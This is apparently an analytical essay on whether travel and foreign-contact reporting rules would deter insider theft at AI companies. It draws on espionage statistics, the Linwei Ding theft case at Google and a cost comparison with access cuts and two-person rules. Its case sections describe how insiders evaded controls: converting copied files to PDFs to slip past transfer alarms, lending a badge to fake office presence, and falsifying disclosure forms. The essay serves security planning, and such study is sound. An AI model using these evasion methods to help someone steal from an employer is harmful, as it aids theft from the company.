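US agencies and contractors began reporting under SEAD 3 at different times, so researchers could in principle compare workforces to see whether reporting reduces espionage. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, and known spies are too rare for it to show much. The fullest public study, Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), counts 37 people who held a clearance when they began spying between 1990 and 2015, or about 14 every ten years. If a rule prevented a third of these cases, the ten-year total would fall to nine or ten, a difference that chance could easily produce.

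### Americans who spied

Herbig wrote her study for the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the US Defense Department set up in 1986 after the Navy radioman John Walker was caught spying. The study covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences between 1947 and 2015, and draws on press reports, court papers and other open sources. She groups the offenders by when their offences began. The percentages below come from her counts.

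| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Recruited by a foreign intelligence service | 39% | 20% | 24% |
| Recruited by friends or family | 10% | 16% | 17% |
| Had foreign relatives | 53% | 24% | 46% |
| Had foreign business contacts or acquaintances | 18% | 19% | 58% |
| Began spying outside the United States | 41% | 22% | 18% |

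Most spies in the latest group volunteered, typically by contacting an embassy. A volunteer has no suspicious approach to report and is unlikely to tell a security officer about visiting an embassy. Early reporting seems most likely to have helped with the 24 per cent whom foreign services recruited.

The evidence on travel is indirect. Since 1990, about 31 per cent of the known places where spies handed over information were outside the country. Travel notices could have recorded some of the trips to those places, but would have revealed nothing about their purpose unless the spy was careless.

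An earlier analysis, Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers*, covered 148 cases up to 1998 and found that 39 per cent of offenders had foreign relatives. The share was 70 per cent among those recruited by foreign services and 33 per cent among volunteers. However, the relatives played no part in most recruitments and usually lived in or came from friendly countries. A rule limited to relatives in hostile countries would therefore have missed most of these ties.

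Fischer writes that foreign relatives are much less common among cleared staff in general, but gives no figure. If the share were 20 per cent, someone with foreign relatives would be about 2.6 times as likely to spy as someone without them. If one cleared person in 100,000 spies, the risk would be about 2 in 100,000 for those with foreign relatives and 0.8 in 100,000 for those without, so an analyst would learn almost nothing about whether an engineer is a spy from knowing only that she has a brother abroad.

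Coercion played some part for only two of the 67 people who began spying after 1989, and it was nobody's main motive. Herbig attributes the decline in coercion partly to the end of Communist rule in Eastern Europe, which had given the Soviet bloc power over people's relatives there. The figure could be misleading for an AI company, because everyone in the sample was an American citizen. An engineer whose parents live under an authoritarian government is easier to threaten.

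### Reporting duties that spies evaded

Benjamin Bishop, a defence contractor in Hawaii with a Top Secret clearance, met a Chinese graduate student at a conference in 2011 and began an affair with her. His clearance required him to disclose foreign contacts. According to Herbig, he gave a masculine version of her name on the form, which hid both the affair and her identity. He later emailed her classified information and was sentenced to more than seven years in prison. The duty to report didn't stop him, though a false name on a form gives an investigator something to check.

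Staff can also evade a reporting rule without falsifying a form if they deal with a foreign contact through an American intermediary. Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman in Louisiana, passed American defence information to a contact in China. One of his sources, James Fondren, had met that contact and exchanged dozens of emails with him. After Fondren returned to a government job in 2001 and regained his clearance, he dealt only with Kuo. Kuo was a naturalised American, so a rule on reporting contact with foreign nationals would not have covered their continuing friendship.

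A rule requiring staff to report suspicious requests, whatever the requester's nationality, would have covered Kuo. He took a second source, the Pentagon analyst Gregg Bergersen, on trips to Las Vegas, paid for his gambling, and then asked for restricted documents. Bergersen could have reported the first request, but by then he had taken Kuo's money, which gave him a strong reason not to.

Travel provided a useful lead in the case of Robert Hoffman, a Navy submarine specialist. A few months before he retired in 2011, he spent three weeks in Belarus and boasted on social media that he had visited its president. The FBI began to follow him, and an agent posing as a Russian later invited him to sell secrets. He agreed within hours and received a 30-year sentence. The case shows that an unusual trip can be worth checking, but the buyer was an FBI agent, so nobody knows whether Hoffman would have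 found a real one.

Travel records can also help investigators follow up on other warning signs. After the CIA officer Jim Nicholson failed a routine polygraph in October 1995, investigators examined his travel and finances. A private company could similarly compare a suspicious login with past travel notices.

### What a sample of caught spies leaves out

A database of known spies omits spies who haven't been caught, and they may be the ones who hid their travel and contacts best. It also omits people who reported an approach and never became spies. The database would therefore include only the cases a reporting rule failed to prevent, however well the rule worked.

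The sample also depends on whom the government chose to charge. Herbig classified one person from the 1980s solely as an unregistered foreign agent, compared with 11 in the latest group. Such people naturally have foreign connections, so part of the rise from 19 to 58 per cent may reflect charging decisions rather than a change in who was spying.

The numbers also change as more cases emerge and definitions widen. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) included only 37 people who began spying after 1989, and 67 per cent of them had volunteered. Nine years later the group had grown to 67 people and the share of volunteers had fallen to 59 per cent. A company should not design its programme around a difference of a few percentage points.

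Most of these offenders gave away documents or knowledge. Ten of the 62 without a current clearance relied on their memory of secrets they had once been allowed to see. These cases are a fair comparison for an engineer who reveals a training method, but not for one who steals weights.

### Why colleagues stay quiet

Where the method of detection is known, tips account for 22 per cent of detections of spies who began spying after 1989, down from 33 per cent in the earliest group. This offers only limited encouragement for a programme that asks staff to report concerns, because a "tip" could come from a colleague, a former spouse or a foreign defector, and Herbig warns that the authorities often conceal how they caught someone.

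PERSEREC treated colleagues' failure to report concerns as a separate problem in Wood and Marshall-Mies (2003), *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*. Research in several sectors suggests that employees want to report a colleague whose behaviour worries them, but not if they would suffer for it. Many are also confused about how to report, and the same person may say both that they would report a colleague and that they wouldn't.

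Colleagues may be the only people able to notice some early signs. Herbig's 2008 study found that 57 of 173 offenders had a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the six to eight months before they tried to spy. A travel form would not reveal a divorce. Innocent people often have such crises too, so a crisis is a better reason to offer someone help than to suspect them. A colleague may also find it much easier to ask the company to help a friend than to report him to security.

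### Linwei Ding at Google

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His is the best-documented case of insider theft at a major AI developer. The stolen secrets concerned the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to train large models, not model weights.

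A judge has since thrown out part of Ding's conviction, on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stand. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release.

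Ding is pursuing an appeal, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google engineer* that in October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him.

The dates and events below come from Mint and NDTV Profit, which rely largely on prosecutors' allegations. The last column is an inference about which control could have detected each event.

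| Date | Event | Possible signal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding begins uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account | Log of transfers to outside accounts |
| About June 2022 | He discusses becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, Rongshu | Report of an outside job offer |
| Late 2022 | He travels to China, visits Rongshu and begins to join investor meetings | Travel notice and return interview |
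| 2 May 2023 | The uploads end | Log of transfers |
| 2023 | He founds his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, and applies to a state-backed talent programme | Declaration of outside work and foreign funding |
| During a trip to promote Zhisuan | An intern uses his badge to make him appear to be in the office | Comparison of badge records with login locations |
| December 2023 | He downloads the files to his own computer less than two weeks before leaving Google | Probably none, since the files had already left |

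A travel rule would have first flagged the Google employee in late 2022, after at least four months of uploads. Suspending his access for that trip would have interrupted the theft, and a good return interview might have uncovered the start-up. A duty to report job offers could have worked earlier, in about June, but still after he had uploaded the first files. Both rules depend on him telling the truth. Prosecutors said he told Google about neither company. He also arranged for someone else to use his badge, so he probably would not have filed an honest travel notice.

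Transfer logs could have given a warning on the first day, but the uploads continued for almost a year. According to the 2024 indictment, Ding copied text from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded those. This explains part of the delay, because an alarm that looked for the original files would have missed the PDFs. Logs are useful only if the company has decided which transfers are suspicious and someone reads the alerts.

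A limit on the volume of data would not have helped either. Prosecutors showed the jury more than 2,000 pages of confidential material, or about 100 megabytes at an assumed 50 kilobytes a page. Under a limit of one megabyte per second, sending that much would take less than two minutes, while sending a two-terabyte weight file would take 23 days.

Combining travel reports with access logs can help a security team detect when someone else is using an employee's badge. If an engineer has reported a trip to Shanghai and her badge opens a door in California while she is away, the team can see at once that someone else has it. If she has not reported the trip, the team could still notice the conflict if she logs in from China on the same day.

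### A recorder that no access log would notice

By contrast, the hidden recorder that an OpenAI engineer is accused of using would leave no trace in the logs of any system holding model weights. If he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him, as a court filing indicates, a foreign-contact reporting rule could have alerted the company at the first serious job discussion, or when the contact became regular.

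OpenAI would have learned from that signal about a job offer, but not about a recorder. Many engineers receive offers from foreign investors, and most never secretly record anyone. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and a trial may change the account considerably. The public details also don't establish whether the contact began before the alleged recording.

The two cases leave many questions unanswered, but they suggest that logs are better for detecting file transfers and that reports may be the only way to learn of a conversation or an offer, if the employee chooses to mention it.

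### What the rules could cost in people

*Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) argues that government action against espionage should bring benefits that outweigh its costs. For an AI company, the largest possible cost is losing researchers, because the industry depends heavily on people born abroad.

The research group MacroPolo studied researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and used the country of their first degree as a proxy for origin. By that measure, 27 per cent of top-tier researchers at American institutions in 2019 came from China and 31 per cent from the United States. By 2022 the shares were 38 and 37 per cent. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University reported in *Keeping Top Talent in the United States* (2019) that more than 80 per cent of foreign students who completed American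 AI doctorates stayed in the country. Both sets of figures are several years old and describe researchers in general, not the staff of frontier developers.

The closest evidence of how suspicion affects staff under such reporting rules comes from universities. From November 2018 to February 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage and related offences. In several cases, prosecutors accused academics of failing to disclose links to Chinese institutions, but not of stealing secrets. A court acquitted one of these academics, the Tennessee engineering professor Anming Hu, in 2021.

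Lee, Li and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 scientists for *Racial Profiling Among Scientists of Chinese Descent*. About 51 per cent of those of Chinese descent felt considerable fear or anxiety about US government surveillance, compared with 12 per cent of the other scientists. For *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country.

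These surveys measured reactions to criminal investigations, which are much more frightening than a company travel form. People who felt threatened may also have been more likely to answer, and those who considered leaving may not leave. But the surveys show that fear can spread far beyond the few people the government charges. A company that punished one engineer of Chinese descent for filing a travel form late might frighten dozens of her colleagues.

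Staff time costs less than losing a researcher could. Under the earlier assumptions, applying the full rules to 200 people takes 700 hours of checking a year, which costs $105,000 at $150 an hour. If a researcher paid $1 million a year resigned over the rules and her job stayed empty for six months, the company would lose work worth several times that amount.

### Whether even-handed rules protect foreign-born staff

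Supporters can reply that clear rules protect the people who fear suspicion. An engineer who knows what to declare is less likely to break a rule by accident. If a colleague later accuses her of hiding a trip to Beijing, she can point to a dated notice. And if everyone follows the same rules, filing a form is no reason to doubt her loyalty.

Under the China Initiative, disputes over what academics should have disclosed became criminal cases. A short, clear rule and an adviser to explain it might have prevented some of these cases. The State Department's experience with contact reporting also lends some support to this approach.

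However, clarity can't remove the main reason for fear if people believe the authorities are watching them because of their ancestry. A rule that applies to everyone still places a greater burden on someone with a large family abroad. Their record also protects them only if the people who read it are fair. The June 2026 licence letter cut off foreign staff by citizenship, regardless of what they had declared.

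No public survey appears to compare the fears of staff at firms with and without such rules. A company could start by surveying its own staff anonymously before the rules begin and again a year later. If the number who feared unfair suspicion fell from 41 to 28 of the illustrative company's 80 foreign-born covered staff, the drop would be just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, though another change during the year, such as the news, might explain it. If the number rose, the company would have a good reason to cut back the questions it asks under the rules.

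### Reports compared with fewer people and a second approver

A rough calculation can compare reporting with two technical measures. The illustrative company originally had 290 people with access to the weights. The assumed baseline, if the company does nothing, is one successful theft by these people every ten years, or 0.1 a year. If reporting prevents half the thefts that begin with a foreign service's approach, and those make up 24 per cent of thefts, as in Herbig's latest group, it prevents 12 per cent of all thefts. Cutting access to 200 people removes 31 per cent of the risk if everyone poses the same risk. The two-person rule is assumed to stop 80 per cent of thefts.

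| Measures in force | Expected thefts a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.100 |
| Reporting only | 0.088 |
| Access cut to 200 people only | 0.069 |
| Two-person rule only | 0.020 |
| Access cut and two-person rule | 0.0138 |
| All three | 0.0121 |

If a theft costs $100 million, reporting alone is worth $1.2 million a year. Once the company has made the other two changes, adding reports is worth about $170,000:

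(0.0138 − 0.0121) × $100 million = $170,000

That is still more than the $105,000 that checking would cost, but a single resignation would eliminate the gain. If the theft cost $1 billion, as it might for the most capable models, reports would be worth $1.7 million even with both controls in place. All these figures depend on guesses, most of all the 80 per cent for the two-person rule. The ranking of the measures is less sensitive to these guesses. Reporting would have to prevent more than 31 per cent of thefts to beat the cut in access, and even stopping every theft that began with an approach from a foreign intelligence service would prevent only 24 per cent.

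The two-person rule may also be weaker than it looks, because spies often work with people they know. In Herbig's study, friends or relatives recruited 11 of the 27 people who were recruited after 1989. Of the 62 offenders without a current clearance, 21 had an accomplice with access to secrets. A company should therefore avoid pairing close friends or couples for approvals and change the pairs regularly. A foreign-contact rule helps little here, since the accomplice may be an American coworker.

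The calculation covers only theft of weights. Neither technical measure protects training methods, so reports of suspicious approaches are relatively more valuable for protecting those methods. The reports also take little effort, because staff file them only when an approach occurs.
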